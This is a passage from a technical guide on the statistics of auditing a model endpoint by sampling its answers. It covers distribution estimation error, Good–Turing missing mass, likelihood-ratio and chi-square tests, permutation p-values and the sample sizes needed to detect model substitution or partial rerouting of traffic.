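The extra factor ln k comes from rare answers that don't appear in the sample. Suppose a prompt has 100,000 possible answers, and the model gives the first with probability 0.9954 and one of the others, unknown to the auditor, with probability 0.0046. About 1% of samples of size 1,000 contain only the first answer. The auditor then can't tell which other answer the model gives, and can only divide the leftover probability evenly among 99,999 candidates. Even if the auditor reserves exactly 0.0046 for them, the KL loss is 0.0046 × ln(99,999), or about 0.053. The total variation error is only about 0.0046, because it doesn't depend on how thinly the auditor spreads the misplaced probability.

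The usual way to prove a lower bound is to show that no test can reliably identify the true distribution among several candidates. van der Hoeven and colleagues found that this method misses the factor ln k because it compares candidates in pairs, while the difficulty is that all of them look the same at once. They instead showed that tests fail even at the easier task of reliably naming any one candidate that is not the true distribution.

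*Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (Mourtada, 2025) closed the remaining gap by showing that the lower of the two rates is correct. The estimate that achieves this rate adds max(1, ln(1/δ)/k) to every count, so an auditor who wants more certainty has to smooth more. Add-one smoothing ignores δ, and its rate has the term ln(1/δ) · ln ln(1/δ) in place of ln k · ln(1/δ). Mourtada also proved that any estimate with the best rate at ordinary confidence levels must have this larger term at extreme ones.

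For most audits the difference is minor. Ignoring constants, the second term of the rate exceeds the first only when δ is below e^(−k/ln k). This threshold is about 0.06 for four categories, 0.01 for ten, and less than one in a billion for a hundred. The theorems also don't help much in choosing a sample size, since the constant in Mourtada's upper bound is 110,000. They show how the difficulty grows, but simulation is a better guide to how many samples an audit needs.

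The raw frequencies reach the total variation rate under KL if no answer is too rare. Van der Hoeven and colleagues prove this when every probability is at least 32 ln(k/δ)/n. For the colour prompt with δ = 0.05, yellow meets this condition once n reaches about 2,800 answers. The auditor would need to know the probabilities to check the condition.

### Answers that have not appeared yet

The missing mass is the total probability of all categories absent from the sample. The raw frequencies assign these categories zero probability, so the total variation error of this estimate is at least the missing mass.

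It can take many samples to see every category at least once. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) applies the coupon collector problem to next-token distributions. If k tokens are equally likely, it takes about k ln k + 0.577k draws on average to see them all, which is about 29 draws for ten tokens and 1.2 million for 100,000. It takes longer if some tokens are rarer than others.

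An auditor can estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of the categories not yet seen, without knowing what those categories are. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised during the Second World War and I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of categories that occurred exactly once, divided by the sample size n. If 200 replies to "name a city" include 30 cities that occur once each, the next reply has an estimated 15% chance of naming a city that has not come up yet.

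To see why this works, remove each answer in turn and check whether its category occurs among the other n − 1. The answers whose category does not are exactly the ones that occurred once. Their share of the sample has expected value

Σ pᵢ(1−pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

which is the expected missing mass after n − 1 answers. The expected missing mass after n answers is smaller by Σ pᵢ²(1−pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, and this is never more than 1/n. The Good–Turing estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, but by a negligible amount in a sample of any useful size.

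Sometimes the auditor cannot put a limit on k, for instance when the categories are whole texts. Then no sample size chosen in advance is enough for every distribution. For any n, the endpoint might be sampling uniformly from so many texts that hardly any of them appears twice among the n answers. A limit on the entropy (the average of −ln pᵢ, a measure of how spread out the distribution is) allows only a weak guarantee. Han and colleagues show that the worst-case error of the frequencies then shrinks like 1/ln n, so halving the error reached with a thousand answers takes about a million.

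Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer (2020), in *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support*, take a different approach and compute the error bound from the sample itself. With probability at least 1 − δ,

TV(p, p̂) ≤ Φ + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where Φ = (1/n) Σ √xᵢ

The count of a category that occurred xᵢ times is uncertain by about √xᵢ, and Φ is the sum of these uncertainties divided by the sample size n. Categories that occurred once contribute 1/n each, so Φ is at least as large as the Good–Turing estimate. If all n replies are different, Φ equals 1 and the bound is rightly uninformative.

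Suppose 10,000 replies are spread evenly over 400 different texts. Then Φ is 0.20 and the second term is 0.04 at 95% confidence, so the error is at most 0.24. An auditor who knew beforehand that only 400 texts were possible could have guaranteed an error of at most 0.11. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no other pairing of an estimate with a bound computed from the data can improve on theirs by more than a constant factor. The second term is large in small samples, and with 100 replies it alone is 0.41.

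Some summaries of a distribution take fewer samples to estimate than the distribution itself. *Minimax Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (Jiao, Venkat and colleagues, 2014) shows that estimating the entropy takes on the order of k/ln k samples, whereas computing it directly from the observed frequencies takes on the order of k. Estimating the number of possible answers also takes about k/ln k, but only if none is too rare (the usual assumption is that each has a probability of at least 1/k). Neither summary is a safe substitute for the distribution. If blue and green exchanged probabilities, the total variation distance would be 0.55, but the entropy and the number of colours would stay the same.

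### Learning twice and comparing

Random errors make two sets of estimated frequencies differ even when the underlying probabilities are the same. If we look for a change by estimating the distribution in January and again in June, the total variation distance between the two sets of frequencies will therefore overestimate the true distance on average.

Two batches of 100 draws from the same uniform distribution on ten categories differ by about 0.17 in total variation distance on average, even though the true distance is zero. For any one category, the difference between the two frequencies has variance 2 × 0.09/100 = 0.0018 and standard deviation 0.042. Its average absolute value is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, or 0.034. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences over all ten categories, so it averages 5 × 0.034 = 0.17. For a uniform distribution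 on k categories and batches of n draws, with plenty of draws per category, the average distance is about √((k−1)/(πn)).

| Average distance between two batches from the same uniform distribution | 100 draws each | 1,000 draws each | 10,000 draws each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 categories | 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 10 categories | 0.17 | 0.054 | 0.017 |
| 100 categories | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.056 |

Real changes are also overestimated on average, because the average of |p̂ᵢ − q̂ᵢ| is never smaller than |pᵢ − qᵢ|. With two batches of a hundred answers to the colour prompt, the estimated distance averages about 0.075 if nothing has changed and 0.12 if the distribution has moved by 0.10. To interpret an observed distance of 0.10, the auditor therefore needs to know how large a distance to expect from sampling alone.

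Correcting the estimate for this bias has a limited benefit. *Minimax Estimation of the L1 Distance* (Jiao, Han and Weissman, 2017) shows that using the distance between two sets of observed frequencies as the estimate gives a worst-case error of order √(k/n), and that the best possible estimator does about as well with n samples as this simple one does with n ln n. At 10,000 samples, the best estimator reduces the error by a factor of about three, but it is considerably more complicated to calculate.

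Estimating the distribution separately from each batch can reveal a change if both estimates are accurate enough. If each is within 0.025 of the true distribution, the auditor can distinguish no change from a change of 0.10 by reporting a change when the observed distance exceeds 0.05. By the bounds above, the auditor needs about 5,200 answers per batch for four colours, and 41 million for 100,000 tokens, to have 95% confidence in the result. Most of those answers go towards estimating the probabilities themselves, which is more than the auditor needs to do to detect a change.

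## How few samples could any test need if both distributions were known?

Suppose the auditor knows exactly both the old colour probabilities and those a changed model would have. The auditor then only has to decide which of the two distributions produced the answers. This takes between about 120 and 300 answers, depending on how reliable the decision has to be, while estimating and comparing took about 5,200 per batch. No real auditor knows this much, but the calculation gives a lower limit, since an auditor who knows less can't manage with fewer answers.

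### The best possible test

When a test reports a change for some set of answers, that set's probability under the old distribution adds to the false-alarm rate, and its probability under the new distribution adds to the power. An auditor with a fixed limit on false alarms should therefore report a change for the data whose probability has grown by the largest factor. Neyman and Pearson (1933) proved in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* that no other rule within the same false-alarm limit has more power.

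With a single answer, the factors are 1.6 for yellow, 1.33 for green, 1.2 for red and 0.86 for blue. If the allowed false-alarm rate is 5%, the best test reports a change only on yellow, which gives a power of 8%. If the allowed rate is 10%, the test uses the remaining 5% to report a change on a third of the green answers as well, and the power is 0.08 + 0.20/3, or about 14.7%. Reporting a change only on red would also have a false-alarm rate of 10%, but its power would be 12%.

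A test that reports a change on a third of green answers has to randomise. Canonne, Kamath and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Structure of Optimal Private Tests for Simple Hypotheses* that the optimal test may need to do this when the data fall exactly on its threshold. With a hundred answers, each possible set of counts has a small probability, so randomising hardly matters.

The proof is short. Let P(x) and Q(x) be the probabilities of a data set x under the old and new distributions, and let φ(x) be the probability that a test reports a change when it sees x. The likelihood-ratio test φ* always reports a change if Q(x) > cP(x), never does if Q(x) < cP(x), and may randomise if the two are equal. For any other test φ,

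Σ (φ*(x) − φ(x)) · (Q(x) − cP(x)) ≥ 0

No term in this sum can be negative. Where the second bracket is positive, φ* equals 1, so the first bracket is at least zero. Where the second is negative, φ* equals 0, so the first is at most zero. Multiplying out gives

power of φ* − power of φ ≥ c · (false-alarm rate of φ* − false-alarm rate of φ)

If φ's false-alarm rate is no higher than φ*'s, the right-hand side is at least zero, so φ cannot have more power than φ*.

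For independent answers, the logarithm of Q(x)/P(x) is the weighted sum of counts from the discussion of sufficiency:

Λ = Σ xᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

Suppose a hundred answers split into 62 blue, 18 green, 12 red and 8 yellow. Then Λ = −9.56 + 5.18 + 2.19 + 3.76 = 1.57. With a hundred answers, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is about 1.2. Λ is above it, so the auditor reports a change. This test has a power of about 71%.

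A simpler method, majority vote, assigns each answer to the distribution that makes it more likely, then picks the distribution with the most answers. Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026) compare this with the likelihood-ratio test in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence*. Let d be the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, a symmetric relative of KL. By their bounds, on the order of 1/d samples are enough for the likelihood-ratio test, and on the order of 1/d² are enough for majority vote.

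Voting wastes information, but their theorem about it fails for the colour prompt. A blue answer counts as a vote for the old distribution, and any other colour counts as a vote for the new one. After the change 60% of answers are still blue, so the majority nearly always favours the old distribution, and more answers make this more certain. The proof uses an error rate of 45% per vote under either distribution, which is the average of the actual rates, 30% under the old distribution and 60% under the new. An auditor who counts votes has to set the threshold between 30% and 40% non-blue answers.

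### The sample size for a small change

When the change is small, a normal approximation gives the sample size directly. Write dᵢ = qᵢ − pᵢ. The weight of answer i is then

ln(1 + dᵢ/pᵢ) ≈ dᵢ/pᵢ − dᵢ²/(2pᵢ²)

Because the changes dᵢ sum to zero, this averages −χ²/2 over the old distribution and +χ²/2 over the new one. The variance is about χ² in both cases. After n answers, Λ is therefore roughly normal with standard deviation √(nχ²), and its mean is −nχ²/2 under the old distribution and +nχ²/2 under the new one. The two means are √(nχ²) standard deviations apart.

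For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold has to be 1.645 standard deviations above the old mean. The power is then

Φ(√(nχ²) − 1.645)

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Chauvin and colleagues prove a version of this formula for a model whose weights shift slightly. In their setting, a squared signal-to-noise ratio takes the place of nχ². A power of 80% requires √(nχ²) = 1.645 + 0.842, and therefore

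n ≈ 6.2/χ²

In the colour example this is 6.18/0.053, or about 117 answers. For a false-alarm rate of 1% and a power of 95%, the constant rises from 6.18 to 15.8, and the number of answers rises to about 298.

The approximation slightly underestimates the number of answers needed here. Λ varies a little more under the new distribution than under the old, and its distribution is skewed because yellow is rare but has a large weight. A calculation that allows for both effects gives a power of about 77% with 117 answers, and reaching 80% takes a little under 130.

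### How quickly missed changes become rare

Stein's lemma describes what happens as the sample grows while the false-alarm rate stays fixed. The best test's miss rate (the probability of overlooking a real change) then falls roughly like

e^(−n·KL(p, q))

with the old distribution first. In the colour example KL(p, q) is 0.0230, so in the long run every extra hundred answers cut the miss rate by a factor of about ten.

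This rate comes from the average of Λ, which is −0.0230n when nothing has changed. The auditor can therefore set the threshold t only slightly above that average and still have few false alarms. The test misses a change when Λ is below t. Every such data set is at most eᵗ times as likely under the new distribution as under the old, so these data sets have total probability at most eᵗ under the new distribution. By the lemma, no other test achieves a faster exponential rate.

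The gap between t and −0.0230n grows like √n, so exp(−0.0230n) is a poor estimate of the miss rate at practical sample sizes. It implies that 70 answers are enough for 80% power, but the power at 70 is about 58%. With 1,000 answers it gives a miss rate of one in ten billion, while the real rate is about one in ten million. In *Finite-Sample Binary Hypothesis Testing via Rényi Divergences*, Bruno, Vandenbroucque and Esposito (2026) object that such asymptotic results guarantee nothing at a given sample size, and they derive bounds that hold at finite sample sizes.

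Their bounds also cover an auditor who can tolerate some missed changes but almost no false alarms. Such an auditor needs about ln(1/α)/KL(q, p) answers, where α is the false-alarm rate and q is the new distribution. By this formula, a false-alarm rate of one in a million would take about 560 colour answers, and somewhat more in practice. That is still a modest number for a rate 50,000 times lower than 5%.

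### The Hellinger rule

The squared Hellinger distance gives bounds that hold at every sample size. For n answers, as for one, the smallest possible sum of the two error probabilities is one minus the total variation distance, now taken between the distributions of the whole sample. This equals Σ min(P(x), Q(x)). The smaller of two numbers is never more than the square root of their product, so

Σ min(P(x), Q(x)) ≤ Σ √(P(x)Q(x)) = (1 − H²)ⁿ ≤ e^(−nH²)

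Therefore, ln(1/δ)/H² answers are enough to bring the sum of the errors down to δ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that this sum is at least ½(1 − H²)²ⁿ after n answers. For the colour prompt, where H² is 0.0059, bringing the sum down to 0.25 (for example, 5% false alarms plus 20% misses) requires between 59 and 234 answers.

Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, state the general rule that an auditor who wants both error rates to be at most δ needs on the order of ln(1/δ)/H² samples. The rule requires δ to be at most 1/4 and H² to be at most 0.125. The limit on H² excludes pairs of distributions so different that one or two samples are enough to tell them apart.

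The rule also shows how much total variation can reveal about the cost. The inequalities ½TV² ≤ H² ≤ TV, already used for the colour example, have a short proof in *Robust hypothesis testing and distribution estimation in Hellinger distance*. For the upper bound, (√p − √q)² is at most |√p − √q| · (√p + √q), which is |p − q|, so H² is at most TV. For the lower bound, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

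(Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ|)² ≤ Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² · Σ(√pᵢ + √qᵢ)²

The last sum is at most 4 and the one before it is 2H², so 4TV² is at most 8H². Detecting a change of size ε in total variation can therefore take anywhere from order 1/ε to order 1/ε² samples.

### Equal distances, unequal costs

Canonne, Kamath and colleagues give an example of a change at each end of this range. It takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses to tell apart two nearly fair coins with biases on opposite sides of one half, but only about 1/ε to tell a coin that never lands heads from one that does so with probability ε.

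In each case in the table below, one answer's probability rises by one percentage point, so the total variation distance is 0.01. The numbers are for a false-alarm rate of at most 5% and a power of 80%.

| Change in one answer's probability | Answers by the formula 6.2/χ² | Answers by direct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | 15,500 | 15,500 |
| 10% to 11% | 5,600 | 5,800 |
| 1% to 2% | 610 | 850 |
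| 0% to 1% | 0 (χ² is infinite) | 160 |

A shift from 50% to 51% is hard to detect because sampling noise shrinks only with the square root of n. If the old model never gives a particular answer, however, seeing that answer once is conclusive. If the new model gives it 1% of the time, the chance of seeing it at least once in n answers is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This reaches 95% at about 300 answers, some fifty times fewer than the 15,500 needed for the shift from 50% to 51%. The table also shows that the normal approximation fails for rare answers, because their expected counts are too small.

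An auditor can lose this advantage by testing only the event whose probability changes most, which is the event that defines the total variation distance. *Robust hypothesis testing and distribution estimation in Hellinger distance* gives a three-answer example. In a version of it, the old probabilities are 0.49, 0.51 and 0, and the new ones are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. The event with the largest change is "first or third answer", which goes from 0.49 to 0.51. Detecting that shift takes about 3,900 answers, but waiting for the third answer to appear takes about 300, even for 95% power.

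The number of samples needed also depends on whether an answer appears or disappears. If an answer that had a 1% chance disappears, the auditor can only observe its absence, which could be luck. The auditor needs about 300 answers without it to keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 1,375 to reduce that rate to one in a million. A newly appearing answer causes no false alarms at any sample size, because the original model never gives it. Pensia and colleagues use this pair of distributions to show that, when the auditor wants very different error rates, the number of samples needed can depend on which distribution is the reference. The Hellinger distance is symmetric, so it cannot reflect this.

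### Rare behaviour

The same arithmetic applies to rare behaviour that worries an auditor, such as an occasional dangerous reply. If the probability of such a reply is r, the chance that n replies include no dangerous one is (1 − r)ⁿ, or about e^(−nr). This falls to 5% when nr is about 3. If r is 1 in 10,000, the auditor therefore needs about 30,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous reply.

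If the model is otherwise unchanged, no analysis can make up for having too few answers. A sample of 1,000 answers has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one of the rare replies. If it contains none, it looks exactly like a sample from the old model, so no test can have a power more than 9.5 percentage points above its false-alarm rate.

If the old model already gave the rare reply occasionally, the auditor has to compare counts, which takes more answers. Detecting a doubling in probability from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, with 5% false alarms and 80% power, takes about 85,000 answers. In that many answers, the auditor would expect 8.5 rare replies at the old probability and 17 at the new one.

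### When only some requests go to another model

A provider may send only a fraction w of requests to a different model. If each request has this chance independently of the others, the auditor samples from the mixture (1 − w)p + wq. Its difference from the old distribution is

(1 − w)pᵢ + wqᵢ − pᵢ = w(qᵢ − pᵢ)

All the differences and the total variation distance shrink by the factor w. The chi-square divergence squares the differences, so it shrinks by w², and the number of answers needed grows by a factor of 1/w². If a tenth of the traffic goes to the substitute, detecting it takes a hundred times as many answers as it would if all the traffic did.

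The exception is again an answer that the original model never gives. If the other model gives it with probability s, it appears in the mixture with probability ws, and the auditor needs about 3/(ws) answers to see it with 95% probability. The number of answers needed then grows only in proportion to 1/w. The table compares the colour example with a substitute that names a fifth colour 5% of the time. The smaller shares in the table come from the routing fault at Anthropic, at its start and in its worst hour.

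| Share of requests sent to the other model | Total variation, colour example | Chi-square, colour example | Answers for 80% power, colour example | Answers to see the fifth colour with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.053 | 117 | 59 |
| 16% | 0.016 | 0.0014 | 4,600 | 370 |
| 0.8% | 0.0008 | 0.0000034 | 1.8 million | 7,500 |

At 16%, an auditor using the colour prompt would have had to collect all 4,600 answers within that worst hour. At 0.8%, sampling the prompt is hopeless unless the substitute gives an answer that identifies it.

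The independence assumption matters here too. If the provider assigns each customer to a single server, an auditor with one account might always get the original model or always get the substitute. Sampling from several accounts would then help more than sending more requests from one.

### Why this is a floor

All these numbers are for an auditor who knows the new distribution, which a real auditor does not. The Neyman–Pearson test is the best at detecting this particular change, so a test that must also catch other changes needs at least as many answers to reach the same power against it.

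The Neyman–Pearson test can also fail against a change that the auditor did not expect. Suppose the model again moves by a total variation distance of 0.10, but in the opposite direction, to 0.80 blue, 0.10 green, 0.08 red and 0.02 yellow. Λ then falls instead of rising, and with 117 answers the test almost never reports a change.

Small errors in the assumed distributions can also cause trouble, since a probability wrongly set to zero makes Λ infinite. *Robust hypothesis testing and distribution estimation in Hellinger distance* proposes replacing the weight ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) with (qᵢ − pᵢ)/(qᵢ + pᵢ), which always lies between −1 and 1. This test needs the same number of samples as the optimal one up to a constant factor, and it still works if the true distribution is much closer in Hellinger distance to one of the two candidates than to the other. For the colours, the new weights are −0.077, 0.143,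 0.091 and 0.231, almost exactly half the old ones, so the auditor loses very little power by using them.

The bounded weights still require a specific q. Balakrishnan and Wasserman's *Hypothesis Testing For Densities and High-Dimensional Multinomials* (2017) studies identity tests, which do not need one. These tests, including the chi-square test, have to divide their power among many possible alternatives to the reference distribution.

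## How do chi-square and other divergence tests work, and when can their p-values be trusted?

An auditor can test for a change without having a particular new distribution in mind, by measuring how far the observed counts are from the counts expected under the old distribution. The auditor usually reports a change when the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if nothing has changed, is small. Statistical software normally calculates the p-value with a chi-square formula, which works well when nearly every answer has an expected count of five or more but can be badly wrong when many answers are rare.

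### Pearson's statistic

The oldest of these measures comes from Pearson (1900), in *On the criterion that a given system of deviations from the probable*. It compares each count xᵢ with its expected value npᵢ:

X² = Σ (xᵢ − npᵢ)² / (npᵢ)

This is n times the chi-square divergence of the observed frequencies from p. To find its distribution when nothing has changed, write eᵢ = (xᵢ − npᵢ)/√(npᵢ), so that X² = Σ eᵢ². For large n the counts are roughly normal. Their frequencies have covariance (diag(p) − ppᵀ)/n, and rescaling turns this into

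I − uuᵀ, with u = (√p₁, …, √pₖ)

for the vector e. The vector u has length one, because the probabilities add up to one. So e has variance 1 in every direction at right angles to u and variance 0 along u itself. (The component along u is Σ(xᵢ − npᵢ)/√n, which is always zero because the counts add up to n.) That leaves k−1 independent standard normal components, and X² is the sum of their squares. Statisticians call the distribution of such a sum chi-square with k−1 degrees of freedom.

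With four colours, X² has three degrees of freedom, so when nothing has changed it averages 3 and exceeds 7.81 in 5% of samples. The hundred answers from the previous example, 62 blue, 18 green, 12 red and 8 yellow, give X² = 0.91 + 0.60 + 0.40 + 1.80 = 3.71 and a p-value of 0.29. An auditor using Pearson's test would not report a change, although the auditor who knew the new distribution reported one from the same counts.

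### The likelihood-ratio statistic and its relatives

The main rival to Pearson's statistic is

G = 2 Σ xᵢ ln(xᵢ/(npᵢ)) = 2n · KL(p̂, p)

The statistic G is twice the log-likelihood ratio between p̂, the distribution that best fits the counts, and the reference p. For the hundred answers, G is 3.41, with a p-value of 0.33.

In 1984 Noel Cressie and Timothy Read put both statistics into one family, indexed by a number λ:

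2/(λ(λ+1)) · Σ xᵢ [(xᵢ/(npᵢ))^λ − 1]

Setting λ = 1 gives Pearson's X², and letting λ go to 0 gives G. At λ = −½ the formula becomes 8n times the squared Hellinger distance. To see why the members agree near the reference, write each count as npᵢ(1 + uᵢ), where uᵢ is its relative error. The terms linear in uᵢ cancel, and what remains is

Σ npᵢuᵢ² + ((λ−1)/3) Σ npᵢuᵢ³ + …

The first sum is X², which doesn't depend on λ, so when all the relative errors are small, every member of the family has nearly the same value and the same chi-square limit. For the change in the colour prompt, the chi-square divergence is 0.053, twice the KL divergence is 0.049, and eight times the squared Hellinger distance is 0.047.

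When an expected count is small, the relative errors are large and the two statistics no longer agree. Each answer's contribution to G is easier to see when G is written as 2Σ[xᵢ ln(xᵢ/mᵢ) − xᵢ + mᵢ], where mᵢ = npᵢ and the added terms sum to zero. G is more sensitive to missing answers. An answer that was expected twice and never came up adds 4 to G and 2 to Pearson's statistic. Pearson's statistic is more sensitive to unexpected answers. An answer with an expected count of 0.1 that came up once adds 8.1 to Pearson's statistic and only 2.8 to G.

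### What it costs not to know the new distribution

If the distribution changes to q, the vector e keeps roughly the same noise, but its mean moves a distance of √(nχ²) from zero. X² then approximately follows a noncentral chi-square distribution with mean k − 1 + nχ². With three degrees of freedom, a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power require nχ² = 10.9. For the colour prompt, where χ² = 0.053, n must be 10.9/0.053, or about 206 answers.

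With known distributions, the auditor needed at least 117 answers, from nχ² = 6.2. The Neyman–Pearson test used only the component of e that points towards the expected change. Pearson's statistic adds up the squares of all three components, two of which are pure noise here, and it also covers changes in the opposite direction. Covering both directions raises the required nχ² from 6.2 to 7.8, and the two noisy components raise it to 10.9. The requirement grows with the number of categories. With ten categories and the same chi-square divergence, the auditor would need about 295 answers.

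When the auditor has samples of sizes n and m and knows neither distribution, the statistic becomes

X² = (nm/(n+m)) · Σ (p̂ᵢ − q̂ᵢ)² / r̂ᵢ

where r̂ᵢ is the frequency of answer i in the two samples pooled together. It has the same k−1 degrees of freedom. If the samples are equal, nm/(n+m) is n/2, since both sets of frequencies are noisy, and the auditor needs about twice as many answers on each side, or roughly 410. That estimate keeps the old probabilities in the denominators. The pooled frequencies are higher for the three colours that became more common, and using them raises the figure to about 460.

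| What the auditor knows | Answers for 80% power with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Old and new distributions | 117 |
| The old distribution and the pattern of the change, but not its direction | 148 |
| Only the old distribution | 206 |
| Neither | about 460 on each side |

With a larger stored reference, each later audit needs fewer new answers. With 1,000 stored answers, as in the relay audits by Miao and colleagues, about 280 new ones are enough. A small reference limits the test's power, because nm/(n+m) is always less than the smaller of the two sample sizes. With only 200 stored answers, the power to detect the colour change never exceeds about 70%, however many new answers the auditor collects. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, derives a similar condition for a related test and advises enlarging the reference first when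 the condition is not met.

### Which statistic is better?

Hoeffding (1965), in *Asymptotically Optimal Tests for Multinomial Distributions*, compared the likelihood-ratio and chi-square tests for a fixed number of categories and a false-alarm rate that shrinks as the sample grows. Under those conditions, the likelihood-ratio test is considerably more powerful against most alternatives.

The argument uses Sanov's theorem. If the true distribution is p, the probability that the observed frequencies land in some set is at most (n+1)ᵏ · e^(−nD), where D is the smallest value of KL(f, p) for any f in the set. There is also a lower bound with the same exponent. A test with a false-alarm rate of about e^(−nc) therefore cannot report a change for any frequencies within KL divergence c of p. The G test reports a change for all other frequencies. Any other test with that false-alarm rate therefore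 has a probability of missing a change that shrinks no faster, in its exponential rate, than the G test's.

Grootveld, Chen and Gandikota (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Tests for One- and Two-Sample Problems*, give a short proof that if c shrinks slowly to zero and the true distribution is q, the miss rate falls like e^(−n·KL(p, q)). The accepted frequencies then all lie close to p, and the miss rate is the chance of landing among them. Stein's lemma gives the same rate for an auditor who knows q. They also show that for two samples of size n, the best possible miss rate falls like (1 − H²)²ⁿ. For the colours, that is about e^(−0.0119n), compared with e^(−0.0230n) when the reference is known, so the two-sample test again needs about twice as many answers on each side.

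Not knowing q doesn't change the error exponent, but it does require 89 more colour answers to reach 80% power. The factor (n+1)ᵏ accounts for this difference. With 1,000 answers and four colours, the bound guarantees a false-alarm rate of 5% only if the threshold on KL is about 0.031, which is above the 0.0245 the auditor wants to detect. The chi-square approximation puts the threshold at 0.0039. Hoeffding's theorem is a poor guide to sample sizes of this order and is more useful as a result about extremely low error rates.

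The result need not hold when k grows along with n, because the factor (n+1)ᵏ is then no longer negligible. Balakrishnan and Wasserman report that Hoeffding, building on an unpublished result of Charles Stein, showed that the chi-square test can dominate the likelihood-ratio test in this case. Koehler and Larntz (1978), in *An Empirical Investigation of Goodness-of-Fit Statistics for Sparse Multinomials*, found the same pattern in simulations with a uniform reference. Pearson's test was slightly better against small changes and much better when the new distribution concentrated on a few answers. G was better when a few answers nearly vanished and the rest stayed equal, as its double weight for missing answers would suggest. For moderately large k, Pearson's test is better over a much larger region than G is. Neither is the best available test when k is very large, and the next section covers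 the truncated chi-square tests designed for that case.

### When the chi-square formula fails

The normal approximation fails when expected counts are small. William Cochran's influential 1954 rule requires an expected count of at least five for most categories and at least one for the rest. This rule is much too strict for Pearson's statistic with a uniform reference. Koehler and Larntz simulated 2,500 samples for each of many combinations of n, k and reference, and found the formula reasonably accurate once n and n²/k are both at least 10. By that standard, 32 answers are enough for 100 equally likely categories.

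G is far less forgiving. The false-alarm rates below are theirs, for a nominal rate of 5% and a uniform reference.

| Categories | Expected count in each | Actual false-alarm rate of G |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 5 | 12.6% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 97.8% |

The last row is easy to check. A category with an expected count of 1 adds about 1.15 to G on average, instead of 1. Over 1,000 categories, G averages 1,147, while the 5% threshold is about 1,073, so nearly every sample from an unchanged model exceeds the threshold. Agresti and Yang (1987) also found, in simulations of sparse two-way tables, that Pearson's statistic stays closer to its chi-square limit than G does.

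Uneven references also make Pearson's p-values unreliable. Suppose the auditor of the colour prompt adds a fifth category for replies that are not colours, which the model gives once in 10,000 answers. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the expected count for that category is 0.1. There is a 9.5% chance of at least one such reply, and a single one adds 8.1 to Pearson's statistic. The threshold with five categories is 9.49, so the false-alarm rate is about 9% instead of the intended 5%. With G, it is about 3%.

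A reference probability wrongly set to zero is worse, since it can make either statistic infinite. The two-sample versions avoid this problem because the pooled frequency of any observed answer is positive, but a plain KL divergence between two sets of observed frequencies can still be infinite. Ba recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence for such data. For two samples of size n each, it equals G divided by 4n.

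The simplest remedy is to merge rare answers into one category, provided the auditor chooses which ones using only the reference. Having fewer categories may also increase power. Quine and Robinson (1985), in *Efficiencies of Chi-Square and Likelihood Ratio Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, concluded that the number of classes should not be very large if one can suitably restrict the alternatives. *χ2 and classical exact tests often wildly misreport significance* (2011) recommends using the root-mean-square difference, which has no denominators, alongside G, because dividing by tiny probabilities reduces power even when the p-value is right.

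### Getting the p-value without a formula

An auditor who knows the reference distribution p can skip the approximation by simulating the unchanged model. The auditor draws B artificial samples of size n from p, computes the statistic for each, and counts the number b that are at least as large as the observed one. The p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + B), and it keeps the false-alarm rate at or below its nominal value for any statistic and any sample size. For small problems, the auditor can instead compute the p-value exactly by adding up the probabilities of all possible counts whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one. A computer can easily enumerate the 176,851 ways to split a hundred answers over four categories, but with ten categories there are about 4 trillion.

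With two samples, there is no known distribution to simulate from, because the model's distribution is unknown even if it hasn't changed. Mehta and Patel (1997), in *Exact Inference for Categorical Data*, describe this as the central difficulty, since the hypothesis of no change reduces the number of unknown parameters but does not remove them. Conditioning on the pooled counts does remove them, because those counts are a sufficient statistic when both samples come from the same distribution. Every way of splitting the n + m answers into groups of size n and m is then equally likely. A permutation test shuffles all the answers together, splits them into groups of those sizes, and recomputes the statistic, repeating this a few thousand times. Its p-value has the same form, (1 + b)/(1 + B), and the same guarantee. If there are several prompts, the auditor has to shuffle within each prompt.

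The guarantee covers only false alarms. If the auditor picks a statistic that is insensitive to the change, the test can miss it even though the p-value is correct. The guarantee also requires the answers to be interchangeable. If a cache returns the same reply ten times in a row, shuffling separates repeats that the real endpoint would return together, and the p-value comes out too small.

A new answer is weaker evidence of a change when the reference distribution is known only from a sample. One occurrence proves a change if the answer's reference probability is zero. But if the answer was only absent from an earlier sample of the same size, randomly permuting the pooled answers would put a single occurrence in the later sample half the time. Five occurrences would all land there with probability about 1 in 32, so the new answer must appear at least five times to be significant at the 5%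 level on its own.

### Estimated divergences are too large

An auditor who reports the size of a change along with a p-value has to deal with bias. Since 2n · KL(p̂, p) averages about k − 1 when nothing has changed, the estimated KL divergence averages about

(k − 1)/(2n)

when the true value is zero. For a hundred colour answers this is 0.015, more than half of the 0.0245 that the real change would produce. One can subtract the bias, using the formula or a simulation of the unchanged model. For the chi-square divergence there is an estimate with no bias at all:

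Σ xᵢ(xᵢ − 1)/(n(n−1)pᵢ) − 1

The product xᵢ(xᵢ − 1) counts ordered pairs of separate answers that both fall in category i, and its average is exactly n(n−1)qᵢ² if the answers come from q.

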